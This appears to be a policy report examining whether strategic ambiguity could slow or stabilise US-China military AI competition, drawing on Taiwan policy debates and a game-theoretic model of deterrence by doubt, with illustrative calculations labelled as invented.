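# Strategic Ambiguity and Two-Sided Deterrence in US-China Military AI Competition

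## Military AI competition and what strategic ambiguity means

Strategic ambiguity is the policy of deliberately leaving others unsure of one's commitments, thresholds or capabilities. The best-known example is the United States' refusal to say whether it would fight for Taiwan. The United States and China, each other's main rivals, are building artificial intelligence into their armed forces, and no binding treaty limits what either may build. It is an open question whether ambiguity could slow this build-up or make it less dangerous. The answer depends on what the two countries are competing over and what either would leave unsaid.

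### What the two militaries are building

Much of military AI is software that shortens the time between detecting something and acting on it. A drone or satellite collects images, a model picks out a vehicle, another program matches the target to an available gun or missile, and a planning tool lists options for the commander. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, sorts the competition by level. At the tactical level, both countries want faster intelligence processing and more autonomous drones, which Qi counts among the most direct and intense areas of rivalry. Across a theatre of war, they want to combine intelligence from many services and regions and allocate firepower accordingly. At the strategic level, AI might help the stronger side find and strike the other's nuclear forces, and it might also give leaders bad advice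 in a crisis.

Military AI depends on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, and the United States leads in it. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to monitor the security implications of trade with China. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, finds that the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon still lag behind Nvidia and other American firms, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). The Commission attributes the gap in computing power mainly to US export restrictions.

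Washington's military plans are fairly easy to follow, because Congress argues over them in public. In June 2026 President Trump directed the government and the security agencies to adopt AI faster, through an executive order and, three days later, a national security memorandum. In October the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions in later years. According to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026), the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 includes $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance programme. Of that, $16.9 billion is for unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for supply under attack and $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy".

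Hegseth wants roughly $50 billion more for autonomous and robotic systems from a one-time package of $350 billion. Congress had not approved that package by mid-October, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026), and the House had passed a budget resolution with only $60 billion, largely for munitions and the costs of current wars. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target date of October 2027, that would both buy and deploy autonomous systems.

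China provides no comparable public record. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, warned the same Commission that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was still secretive about its military AI, and said he saw no meaningful AI-enabled autonomy in its lethal weapons at that time. The newer evidence consists of purchase notices, journal articles and exercises. Much of it reaches the public through US congressional bodies, which are not neutral. SANA's *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, a Syrian news agency's account of the Commission's 2026 findings, describes PLA exercises that year in which AI recognised targets, distributed fire and supported command decisions. China also displayed a drone-swarm system called Atlas. The Commission also noted that Chinese researchers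 complain of lacking varied, real-world data to train unmanned systems.

Two House committees found a July 2026 notice in which the PLA sought DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for a cyber training range. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the notice called for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used the model, and a purchase notice is evidence of what a military wants, which may differ from what its units can do.

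Chinese statements differ on AI's role in military command. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA's newspaper can keep its long-standing promise that commanders will stay in charge. Сизов (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, describes an article in which Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, argued that algorithms should draw up the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. The general's article is not policy, but President Xi Jinping had called in July for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology.

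### An arms race or a contest over adoption

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, rejects the phrase "arms race". In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said academics define an arms race as two countries driving each other's defence spending above normal levels. He cited an older Bloomberg count that put AI at about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. He instead sees a competition to adopt AI. Leading American laboratories may be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but that lead gives the US military very little advantage if it is five or ten years behind the frontier in using the technology.

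Recent events support him on adoption. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the White House followed its June orders with an $87.6 billion emergency request that had no dedicated line for AI software, although the war with Iran had drained the accounts military commands use to buy it. Lackey acknowledges that his firm sells such software. The Senate Appropriations Committee has no such commercial interest, and its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also criticizes the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon acquires innovative technologies. US technology also reaches China. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters that the researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for this training.

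His spending argument holds up less well now. Drone Dominance alone accounts for about 3.6% of the nearly $1.5 trillion that the administration proposes for national defence in fiscal 2027, and the line for collaborative autonomy accounts for 0.3%. Whether AI is still a rounding error therefore depends on whether one counts drones that a human steers by remote control. Whether spending is "above normal" also depends on the measure. The senators call their bill the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in US history in real terms, but they note that it is a smaller share of the economy than the Cold War average. They justify it by pointing to Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, so the rivalry with Beijing explains only part of the rise.

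*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works and found a different reason for avoiding the term "arms race." Scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a single weapon. They accept, however, that it could include an arms race in military applications. This seems the fairest description of late 2026, with a slow contest over adoption and the beginning of something closer to an arms race in cheap drones.

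An attempt to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, would be another kind of race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to build it.

Restraint is harder in a contest over how well officers use software that both sides can get than in an arms race. A government can end an arms race by buying fewer weapons, and its rival can check this by counting ships, for example. When the contest is over skill with software, there is much less to count and no obvious point at which to stop.

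### Deterrence, reassurance and the security dilemma

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act because the act would fail or bring too much harm in return. A country that keeps nuclear missiles on hidden submarines deters a first strike because an attacker must expect retaliation. Reassurance means persuading the rival that it will not be harmed if it holds back. When President Biden and President Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons, each gave the other some reason not to fear a launch decided by a machine. Deterrence needs reassurance because a rival that expects to be attacked whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

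"Two-sided deterrence" can mean dual deterrence or mutual deterrence. In dual deterrence, an outside power restrains two rivals, as the United States tries to do with Beijing and Taipei. In mutual deterrence, two rivals each hold back because the other can inflict unacceptable harm, as the nuclear powers do. No outside power is strong enough to restrain both Washington and Beijing in military AI, so ambiguity between them would have to work through mutual deterrence or something other than deterrence. If ambiguity succeeded over Taiwan, that would not by itself show that it can work in either of these ways.

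A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another into doing the same, leaving both less safe. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, traces the idea to the political scientist John Herz, who described it in 1950, and applies it to AI. Washington restricts technology exports in the name of national security, but Beijing sees the restrictions as an attempt to contain China and preserve American dominance, which further reduces trust.

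Xiao, of Tsinghua University, traces the security dilemma to uncertainty about what others intend. Strategic ambiguity creates such uncertainty on purpose, so anyone who argues that it will calm the competition would have to show that some kinds of doubt make a rival cautious without making it afraid. Qi considers the rivalry worse than a security dilemma because each country hopes new technology will shift the balance in its favor, rather than merely wanting to keep what it has. Reassurance does little to reduce that ambition, even though it can ease a fear of attack.

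### Four things a state can leave ambiguous

A state can be ambiguous about whether it will respond to an attack. For example, Washington could refuse to say beforehand whether it would retaliate if Chinese hackers corrupted the training data of a US targeting model. Some scholars recommend the opposite. Hatz describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

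A state can threaten a response clearly but stay vague about what would trigger it. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a scheme Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, each state threatens to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. A government could make that threat without saying which data centre, training run or level of ability would count as such a bid. The rival would then have to guess how far it could safely go, and might stop early or go too far.

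A state can be ambiguous about what it possesses. China, for example, can fly a swarm of drones in public without revealing whether they choose their own targets. Stokes observes that the lack of a crew indicates little about how far an aircraft can act on its own, because the autonomy lies in the software. Some of this doubt is deliberate policy, and some exists because satellites cannot photograph code. Only the deliberate part is strategic ambiguity, though a rival may not be able to tell which part is deliberate. A state practices deterrence by doubt when it uses such doubt to discourage attack, leaving open whether it has the weapons to respond to one.

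Two governments can sign the same agreement and interpret it differently. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons keeps humans in control, yet AI may still sift the warning data and rank the options before any human decides. Qi similarly argues that guarding "the button" is not enough because AI is embedded at many points in the chain between people and machines. National rules can be just as open to interpretation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and what that requires depends largely on the meaning of "appropriate".

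A state can be clear about one of these matters and vague about another. For example, it might publish its threshold but hide its weapons, or display its weapons but not say whether it would use them. Arguments about "ambiguity" in general tend to go wrong because evidence that one kind works does little to show whether the other three do.

### Three tests of stability

"Stabilise" is also vague. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, avoids the term "strategic stability" because it has so many competing definitions. Three narrower tests are more useful.

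1. Slower arming. Does the policy give each side less reason to build more or faster? When neither side gains by doing so, the result is arms-race stability.
2. Less incentive to strike first. In a confrontation, does the policy make waiting safer than attacking? When neither side gains by going first, the result is crisis stability.
3. Fewer accidents. Does the policy make it less likely that a malfunction, a misreading or an action nobody ordered leads to fighting?

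A policy can reduce the risk of accidents or war without slowing arming, and the reverse is also true. Qi proposes a crisis channel used only to check whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, faked or spreading. That could well prevent an accident, but it would not reduce either side's arsenal. Hiding capabilities might slow arming, because a state that keeps its rival guessing might feel safe with fewer weapons. But Rendall and colleagues warn that AI "escapes easy counting", so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is stronger and go to war with both expecting to win. They add that fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack even when the fear is unfounded.

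Surveillance can both reduce and increase the incentive to strike first. Scharre notes that drones over Ukraine make it hard to mass troops for an assault, which reduces the reward for surprise. But better sensors might expose submarines and mobile missile launchers, and a government that expects to lose its deterrent has a motive to use it early.

### Ambiguity as a doctrine for military AI

No government is known to have declared strategic ambiguity as its doctrine for military AI, and no author appears to have made a full case for it, though one may well exist in classified papers or less-read journals. The better-known proposals mostly favour clarity. Xiao wants both countries to define and recognise their red lines and to stop extending them. These red lines mark areas closed to cooperation, which is not quite the same as naming what would bring a military response. CNAS recommended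 norms and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines, that reduce the risk of rivals misreading each other. The strategies in Hatz's review include threats of sabotage or retaliation and controls on chips, and some of them could involve vagueness, but none depends on it.

Both governments practise ambiguity piecemeal. Stokes called Beijing's official position on regulating lethal autonomous weapons ambiguous, since it leaves China free to build them if the technology matures, and the American directive leaves its key phrase open to interpretation. This ambiguity may reflect habits of secrecy and drafting more than a strategy for restraining anyone. The case for ambiguity therefore has to be pieced together, mostly from older disputes over territory and nuclear weapons. Washington has relied on ambiguity most openly over Taiwan.

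## How ambiguity over Taiwan deters two parties at once

Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States will not say whether it would fight for Taiwan, and this ambiguity deters both Beijing and Taipei, an effect known as dual deterrence. Beijing must plan for a war against American forces as well as Taiwanese ones, which makes an invasion look far more dangerous. Taipei cannot count on American forces coming to its defense, so it has reason to avoid steps that might provoke an attack, above all a declaration of formal independence.

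### How Washington came to leave the question open

American policy was once much clearer. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to waters off Taiwan in June 1950 to deter an attack by Mao Zedong, as Hass, Blanchette and colleagues recount in *Cross-Strait crossroads*, a set of papers from workshops that the Brookings Institution and RAND began in late 2025. In 1954 the United States signed a mutual defence treaty with the government in Taipei. President Carter ended that alliance on 1 January 1979, when he recognised the government in Beijing. An angry Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which requires Washington to provide Taiwan with defensive weapons. Lissner and Rapp-Hooper, in *A Recipe for Disaster in Taiwan*, describe the act as the basis for an alliance without official relations.

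In *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*, Turpin calls the resulting policy a compromise. Washington wanted to deter an attack on Taiwan and keep unofficial ties with it, but also wanted China's help against the Soviet Union. It could pursue all three goals by not saying whether it would defend Taiwan. In Turpin's account, this uncertainty discouraged Taiwanese leaders from rejecting Beijing's approaches outright and reassured Chinese leaders that Washington was not wholly against them.

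A second ambiguity, over Taiwan's status, supports this one. Under its "One China" policy, the United States recognises Beijing as the sole legal government of China and "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, without endorsing it. Beijing's "One China" principle holds that its sovereignty over the island is not negotiable. The two governments have tolerated this difference since the 1970s.

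### What American officials said in 2026

Official policy did not change in 2026, but President Trump's remarks made it harder to interpret. Xi told him in Beijing in May that mishandling Taiwan could "put the entire relationship in jeopardy", according to The Straits Times' *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*. Trump afterwards described arms sales to the island as a "very good negotiating chip" and held back a package worth about $14 billion. In a television interview he said that Taiwan is close to China and far from the United States. A few days later Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that policy had not changed. In June the American diplomat Michael DeSombre said that Trump supported the Six Assurances, commitments that President Reagan gave Taiwan in 1982. DeSombre gave no date for the arms sale, according to Sim (2026), *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but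 no arms sale timeline*.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi asked that American officials say they "oppose" Taiwanese independence, instead of their current wording, that they "do not support" it. In The Straits Times' *China's Xi presses Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in stark call*, Jennifer Welch, who worked on China and Taiwan at the National Security Council under Biden and Trump, says that "oppose" implies an active effort to contain the people who favour independence, and that Beijing would use the word to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support.

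Trump did not publicly adopt it. He said two days later that he and Xi had not spent much time on Taiwan and that Xi "understands very much how I feel". The White House fact sheet on the summit did not mention the island. David Perdue, the ambassador to Beijing, repeated the older position in The Straits Times' *US policy on Taiwan unchanged after Xi's visit, says top envoy Perdue*: "We don't support independence, and we don't support coercion." When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, China's state news agency reported that Trump said the United States does not support independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), so he kept to the weaker verb even by China's account.

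Perdue also said that Trump and Xi discuss arms sales to Taiwan every time they meet. One of the Six Assurances is that Washington will not consult Beijing about such sales. In one conversation, Trump asked Xi whether he would like to buy some weapons himself. That may not count as consultation, but Taipei has reason to worry about it.

Beijing and Taipei also cannot easily tell whether the delays are a political signal or the result of limited manufacturing capacity. Boston 25 News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* suggests that capacity may explain them more than diplomacy does, and notes that an earlier $11 billion package is going ahead.

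Jacques deLisle, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), calls the result "an unstrategic ambiguity". Under the older policy, no one was sure whether Washington would fight, but its interest in a peaceful settlement looked fairly constant. If American support is negotiable, Beijing may hope to make a deal that lowers the chance of US intervention before it attacks, and Taipei may fear a deal at its expense. Still, deLisle advises against reading too much into passing events, and the official wording so far supports him.

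### How much doubt is enough

A simple calculation shows when the same level of doubt can restrain both governments. The calculation is this report's own and uses invented numbers, so it does not estimate the real odds of war.

Let p be the chance that the United States would intervene if China attacked. If Beijing attacks and the United States stays out, Beijing gains G. If the United States intervenes, Beijing loses L. Leaving Taiwan alone is worth zero. An attack is then worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and Beijing holds back when that is less than zero:

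p > G/(G + L)

Taipei faces a different choice. Suppose that it is considering a declaration of independence and expects China to attack if it goes ahead. With American protection it gains D. If Washington abandons it, it loses M. The declaration is worth pD − (1 − p)M on average, so Taipei holds back when

p < M/(D + M)

With G = 40 and L = 60, Beijing holds back if p is above 0.4. With D = 20 and M = 80, Taipei holds back if p is below 0.8. Both hold back if p is between 0.4 and 0.8. If both governments fully believed a US pledge to fight in all circumstances, p would be 1 and Taipei would be free to declare independence. An equally credible promise to stay out would put p at 0 and leave Beijing free to attack.

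A window exists between the two thresholds only if G × D is less than L × M. With the starting numbers, G × D is 800 and L × M is 4,800, so the window is wide. It narrows if war with the United States becomes less damaging to China, or if independence becomes more attractive to Taiwan.

It also narrows if Beijing expects to lose by waiting. If Chinese leaders came to believe they were losing Taiwan for good, leaving it alone would be worth −W instead of zero, and p would have to exceed (G + W)/(G + L) to stop an attack.

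| Change from the starting numbers | Beijing holds back if p is above | Taipei holds back if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| L falls from 60 to 20 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| L falls from 60 to 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 (window closed) |
| L falls to 20 and D rises from 20 to 40 | 0.67 | 0.67 (window closed) |
| W rises from 0 to 20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| W rises from 0 to 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 (window closed) |

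Once the window has closed, no value of p restrains both governments, however skilfully Washington manages its ambiguity. Washington also has to aim for the window without knowing its limits, because it can only guess what each government thinks it could gain or lose.

Washington also does not set p directly, because Beijing and Taipei each act on their own estimate of it. Ambiguity works best when Beijing overestimates the chance of intervention and Taipei underestimates it, and it fails worst when they err the other way. Boston 25 News reports that in polls over the past five years, about half of Taiwan's public expected American soldiers to come and about half did not. A defender of ambiguity would want roughly this split, although the share of the public that expects intervention is not the same as a president's estimate of the odds.

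The calculation assumes that p is the same whichever side provokes the conflict. Washington could instead promise to fight if China attacked without provocation and to stay out if Taipei had declared independence. If both governments believed this, p would be near 1 for an unprovoked attack and near 0 after a declaration, and both would hold back even where the window had closed. This conditional clarity could therefore deter better than ambiguity. But Beijing and Taipei would disagree about what counts as provocation, and Washington would have to decide who was right during a crisis.

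### The debate over clarity and non-intervention

None of the five policy papers in the Brookings–RAND series recommends keeping the present policy unchanged, but they differ on which way to change it. Much of the disagreement is over whether Taiwan is worth a war, and the rest is over how Beijing would read American signals.

Turpin, who was the National Security Council's director for China in 2018–2019 and now advises the software company Palantir, wants Washington to say that it is willing to defend Taiwan. He argues that Chinese leaders will be deterred only if they are confident that the United States could stop them and would accept the consequences of doing so. Authoritarian governments tend to assume that democracies lack the will to fight, so they are likely to take American vagueness for weakness. China's military growth has raised the value of p needed to deter it, and ambiguity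 encourages Beijing to underestimate p. Turpin describes the commitment he wants as conditional, but he would let American leaders judge whether intervention served their country's interests, which is a looser condition than a rule about who provoked whom.

Declaring that the US would defend Taiwan does little to deter China if the US lacks the means to do so. Kavanagh, in *A strategy for staying out*, points to the 2025 US National Security Strategy, which concedes that without help from allies, American forces cannot maintain the capabilities to deter China along the first island chain, the line of islands off the Asian coast that includes Taiwan. Turpin calls for stronger forces as well as clearer statements, but Kavanagh doubts that Washington can afford stronger forces and expects China to match any increase.

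Clarity might also make waiting look worse to Beijing. If Chinese leaders took a pledge to defend Taiwan as support for permanent separation, W would rise along with p. Michael Swaine argues in the Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* that open American backing for separation would compel Beijing to use force despite the consequences. He considers an unambiguous commitment worse than the current policy.

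Kavanagh and Swaine both want the United States to rule out sending troops to fight for Taiwan, because they regard the island as important but not vital to US interests. Kavanagh expects a war would kill tens or hundreds of thousands on each side and could turn nuclear. She would move American forces back from the Chinese coast, strengthen Japan and the Philippines, sell Taiwan weapons suited to resisting an invasion, make more chips in the United States and seek reciprocal steps from Beijing. She would make the shift as fast as feasible and announce the new policy only when the forces had largely moved. Swaine would keep ambiguity in place for several years while Washington prepared its allies, and then have the president say openly that the United States will not go to war with China over Taiwan.

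Under this calculation, if p is zero, Beijing attacks unless G is zero or less. Both authors give reasons to think G might be that low. An invasion force would have to cross the strait and land on difficult terrain, Taiwan could make the landing bloodier with more missiles and drones, and sanctions would follow. Swaine adds that Russia's troubles in Ukraine have probably taught Beijing that conquest is harder than it looks. A US promise to stay out might also lower W, since Beijing would have less reason to fear that Washington means to keep Taiwan separate forever.

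These are plausible reasons for Chinese patience, but they depend heavily on Taiwan arming itself, and Kavanagh is unsure that it has the money or the political will. Hass and colleagues warn of a spiral. Polls show that Taiwanese support for higher defence spending, longer conscription and armed resistance depends on the belief that the United States would intervene. If that belief fades, Taiwan may do less to defend itself, which would make an attack more tempting. Kavanagh and Swaine also admit that a frightened Taiwan might seek nuclear weapons, and that China would probably attack to prevent it. Kavanagh's case does not depend on any of this, because she would rather accept unification by force than a war between the United States and China. Her goal therefore differs from the one that ambiguity serves.

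In the same series, Bonnie Glaser puts more weight on diplomacy. As Hass and colleagues summarise her paper, she wants American diplomats to tell Chinese leaders that an attack would damage relations beyond repair, and to organise a coalition of countries to discourage force and encourage a peaceful settlement. She also wants Washington to promote talks between Beijing and Taipei. With such a coalition, Beijing would have more to lose from an attack even without a public American promise to send troops, and talks would give it some reason to think that time is not against it. Most contributors to the series see some value in assuring Beijing that Washington would accept any peaceful settlement, though they differ over how much.

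Hass and Blanchette judge that supporters of clarity and supporters of ambiguity disagree because they assume different things about how Beijing interprets American commitments, and that nobody has the evidence to settle the matter. This seems right. Turpin's argument holds only if Chinese leaders take silence as weakness, while the case for ambiguity holds only if they take it as danger, and neither side can show from public evidence which they do.

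### Why decades without an invasion prove little

China has not invaded Taiwan since 1979, but any of several other factors could have kept the peace even if the United States had stated a different policy. For much of that time, China was not capable of invading. Turpin describes the strait in 1982 as a "deep and insurmountable moat", particularly after China's disastrous campaign against Vietnam three years earlier, and Kavanagh notes that American dominance in the area was largely assured in 1979. China also wanted economic aid, technology and help against the Soviet Union from the United States, and later it had a growing economy to protect.

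The absence of a Chinese invasion also does not by itself show whether explicit or vague American promises work better, because China has not invaded Taiwan under either. It did not invade during the quarter-century of the defence treaty, when the American commitment was explicit, or after President Biden said that he would defend the island.

The long peace may be only weak evidence that ambiguity deters Beijing. If, to use invented numbers again, the risk of invasion without ambiguity had been 1% a year, there would still have been about a 62% chance of no invasion in the 47 years to 2026. At 5% a year, that chance would have been only about 9%, and the peace would be much stronger evidence that something was deterring Beijing, though it would not show that ambiguity was the cause. Anyone who credits the policy must first show that China was close to attacking, which is disputed.

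It is just as hard to tell whether US ambiguity restrains Taiwan. Taiwan has not declared formal independence, but China's threat to attack gives it a strong reason not to, whatever Washington says.

Ambiguity did not slow the arms build-up. China now has the world's largest navy, and its forces regularly rehearse attacking or isolating Taiwan. According to Swaine's Quincy Institute brief, China began raising its defence spending faster after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when it fired missiles near the island and Washington sent aircraft carriers. The possibility of US intervention gives Beijing a reason to build forces that could defeat it. Of the three tests of stability, ambiguity over Taiwan may have passed the one about striking first, but it does not support the hope that doubt leads rivals to build less.

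### Moving the argument to military AI

Over Taiwan, Washington has to keep p below a ceiling because too firm a promise might embolden Taipei. In military AI, where deterrence would have to be mutual, there is no protected third party to embolden. Each country only wants its rival to think that crossing a red line would bring a response. This removes the ceiling and the main reason for being vague. A government might still prefer vagueness because promises are burdensome to keep, or because a precise trigger would show a rival how far it could safely go. Those are separate arguments, and Taiwan policy is not a test of them.

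The missing guarantor also matters because an outside power can tell each side that it will restrain the other. When two rivals deter each other, each depends on its opponent for that assurance. Suppose a government sees a chance r that its rival will attack its AI projects even if it holds back, and that it would lose L, as much as it would from retaliation. Its average loss from waiting is then rL, which replaces W. To deter it, the chance of retaliation must exceed (G + rL)/(G + L). With G = 40 and L = 60, the threshold is 0.4 if r is zero and 0.7 if r is one half, and no threat is enough if r is one. Uncertainty about retaliation therefore helps deter a rival only if it does not also make the rival doubt that restraint will keep it safe.

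An invasion is also easy to recognise. China would have to gather ships and troops, and Turpin expects that defenders would detect the preparations. A military can field a better targeting model or let a drone act with less supervision without any comparably visible step. The nearest parallel in the Taiwan dispute is pressure short of war, such as coast guard patrols, cyberattacks and military flights, none of which is serious enough on its own to require an American response. Ambiguity has done poorly at deterring this pressure. Chinese drills around the island have escalated over the past five years, and in June 2026 the coast guard extended its patrols to the waters east of it, according to The Straits Times. Turpin expects that successful deterrence would push Beijing further towards such methods. Military AI also advances mostly in small steps, so it most resembles the part of the Taiwan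 dispute where ambiguity has worked least well.

Taiwan also has a status quo that all three governments can describe, even if they dislike it. The island governs itself without formal independence, and Beijing claims it. Washington can oppose any unilateral change because everyone knows roughly what a change would be. AI has no comparable status quo, so a demand to hold back would require both militaries to agree on which systems to stop using or building. Getting a government to stop something it is already doing is also usually harder than discouraging it from starting.

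Part of the Taiwan analogy still applies to military AI. Uncertainty about a response can deter a distinct and recognisable act if the possible loss is large enough. With a gain of G = 40 and a loss of L = 360, a 10% chance of retaliation is sufficient. Such acts include a physical attack on a data centre and, if the victim can discover who did it, an intrusion into the computers that carry nuclear orders. Neither government would need to specify its response in advance. But the threat would discourage attacks on AI systems rather than the building of them.

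The need to combine threats with assurances and the value of consistency also carry over. Brookings' *Repairing America's signaling on Taiwan* recommends that American leaders adopt a consistent posture, and the confusion after the May summit shows why. A rival has to believe that the chance of a response depends on its own actions. If the chance seems to depend on the progress of trade talks, the rival has more reason to bargain than to hold back.

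## Keeping a rival unsure instead of building weapons

Deterrence by doubt means keeping a rival unsure what weapons a state has, unlike Washington's ambiguity over Taiwan, which concerns what it would do. General Hamdani, an Iraqi Republican Guard commander, coined the phrase to describe Saddam Hussein's vagueness about his weapons. This kind of doubt may save a state the expense of building weapons. It therefore offers the most direct argument that ambiguity could slow an arms build-up, because the ambiguity replaces some of the weapons.

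In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) modeled the idea as a game between two states and worked out when it holds. Their paper is about weapons of mass destruction and does not discuss AI.

### How the game works

State A is strong, and everyone knows that it has advanced weapons. State B is weak and starts without them. B can pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and A sees neither the decision nor the result.

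Only A knows *a*, its own gain from attacking. If A is a dove, *a* is negative, so A would rather not attack even an unarmed B. If A is a hawk, *a* is so large that A attacks even an armed B. An opportunist falls between the two and attacks B only if B is unarmed.

B also has a private type. A normal B wants weapons only to defend itself, while a "crazy" B values them for their own sake and might share them with terrorists. The crazy type is still rational, but its weapons are more dangerous to A.

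| | B is armed | B is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | A gets a − c, B gets g − h | A gets a, B gets −h |
| A holds back | A gets −d, B gets v | Both get 0 |

Here c is A's loss from facing B's weapons in a war, and d is A's expected loss from leaving them in place. An attack does B harm h, and weapons reduce that harm by g. The value of having weapons in peacetime, v, is zero for a normal B and positive for a crazy one. B also pays for its programme and suffers a small loss if it admits inspectors.

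The moves come in this order:

1. A and B each learn their own type.
2. A may send B a message, which costs nothing and need not be honest.
3. B decides whether to pay for the programme.
4. B learns in private whether the programme worked.
5. B admits inspectors or turns them away. The inspectors never make mistakes about weapons, but they cannot tell whether B is crazy.
6. A attacks or holds back.

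On average, c is larger than d, which is why weapons deter an opportunist. For a B that A knows to be crazy, d is larger than c, so A has more reason to attack if B is armed. A crazy B gains more than a normal one from keeping its weapons without being attacked, so it is more eager to show them if that might prevent an attack. A therefore takes any unexpected display as a sign that B is crazy, which gives an armed B a reason to hide its weapons. If an armed B did not fear being taken for crazy, it would always show its weapons, and A would conclude that a B that showed none was unarmed.

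### Why inspections can lead B to arm

If inspections always reveal whether B is armed, an unarmed B has to fear both hawks and opportunists, while an armed B has to fear only hawks. Both types of B therefore pay for the weapons programme unless it is very expensive. A cannot prevent this by promising to leave an unarmed B alone, because an opportunist would break the promise as soon as inspectors reported that B was unarmed.

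If B turns the inspectors away, A has to act on the probability q that B is armed. Attacking is worth a − qc on average, and holding back is worth −qd. A therefore attacks only if

a > q(c − d)

With q = 0.3 and c − d = 10, A does not attack for a gain below 3. An opportunist with a gain of 2 would attack if it knew B was unarmed, but it does not attack when it is unsure. B gets part of the protection of weapons whether or not it has them, so it has less reason to build them.

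A will stay unsure only if there is some real chance that B builds weapons. If A were sure that B never built any, q would be zero and every opportunist would attack, which would give B a reason to build them.

As an invented example, suppose B's programme costs 8 and succeeds half the time, and weapons would cut B's loss in a war from 50 to 10. The programme then saves B an average of 20 if A attacks, so it is worth buying only if the chance of attack is above 40%. Suppose also that B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is a dove, a 30% chance that A's gain is between 0 and 3, a 30% chance that it is between 3 and 10, and a 10% chance that it is higher. If B invests 60% of the time, q is 0.3, the chance of attack is exactly 40%, and B has no reason to change how often it invests. Investing less often would lead more types of A to attack, making the programme worth buying, and investing more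 often would have the opposite effect.

| | Inspections reveal the truth | B turns inspectors away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B invests | 100% | 60% |
| Chance that B becomes armed | 50% | 30% |
| Chance that A attacks | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that A attacks an armed B | 5% | 12% |
| Average result for a normal B | −26 | −20 |

Baliga and Sjöström point out that the same pattern arises without B choosing at random, if B invests only when its programme is cheap and A does not know the cost.

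Doubt also helps A in this example. If c is 25 and d is 15, an opportunist with a gain of 3 loses 4.5 on average under doubt and 6 under inspections, and every other type of A also does better under doubt. But the chance of war is the same in both columns, and a war against an armed B is more than twice as likely under doubt, because some opportunists attack an armed B that they would have left alone if they had known about its weapons. Deterrence by doubt can therefore slow arming without making an attack any less likely.

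### When inspections do better

The result depends on κ, which Baliga and Sjöström call the normalised cost of investing. It is the programme's cost divided by the product of its chance of success and the wartime benefit g. In the example, κ is 8/(0.5 × 40), or 0.4.

If κ is high, a normal B will not arm even when inspectors would expose its weakness. A then has nothing to gain from doubt, and the usual case for inspections is right. If κ is low, B will very probably arm in any case, so doubt prevents little arming and at least some opportunists would rather know the truth. Every type of A prefers doubt only in a middle range:

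1 − F(a\*) < κ < (h/g)[1 − F(0)] − (h/g − 1)[1 − F(c − d\_z)]

F(x) is the probability that A's gain is below x, d\_z is the cost to A of leaving a crazy B armed, and a\* is a cut-off that depends on A's costs and B's chance of success. In the example, if gains between 3 and 10 are equally likely and A would always attack a B it believed was crazy, the range runs from about 0.37 to 0.63. A programme that costs between about 7.4 and 12.5 falls inside this range. The range is fairly narrow, although other numbers would widen or shrink it.

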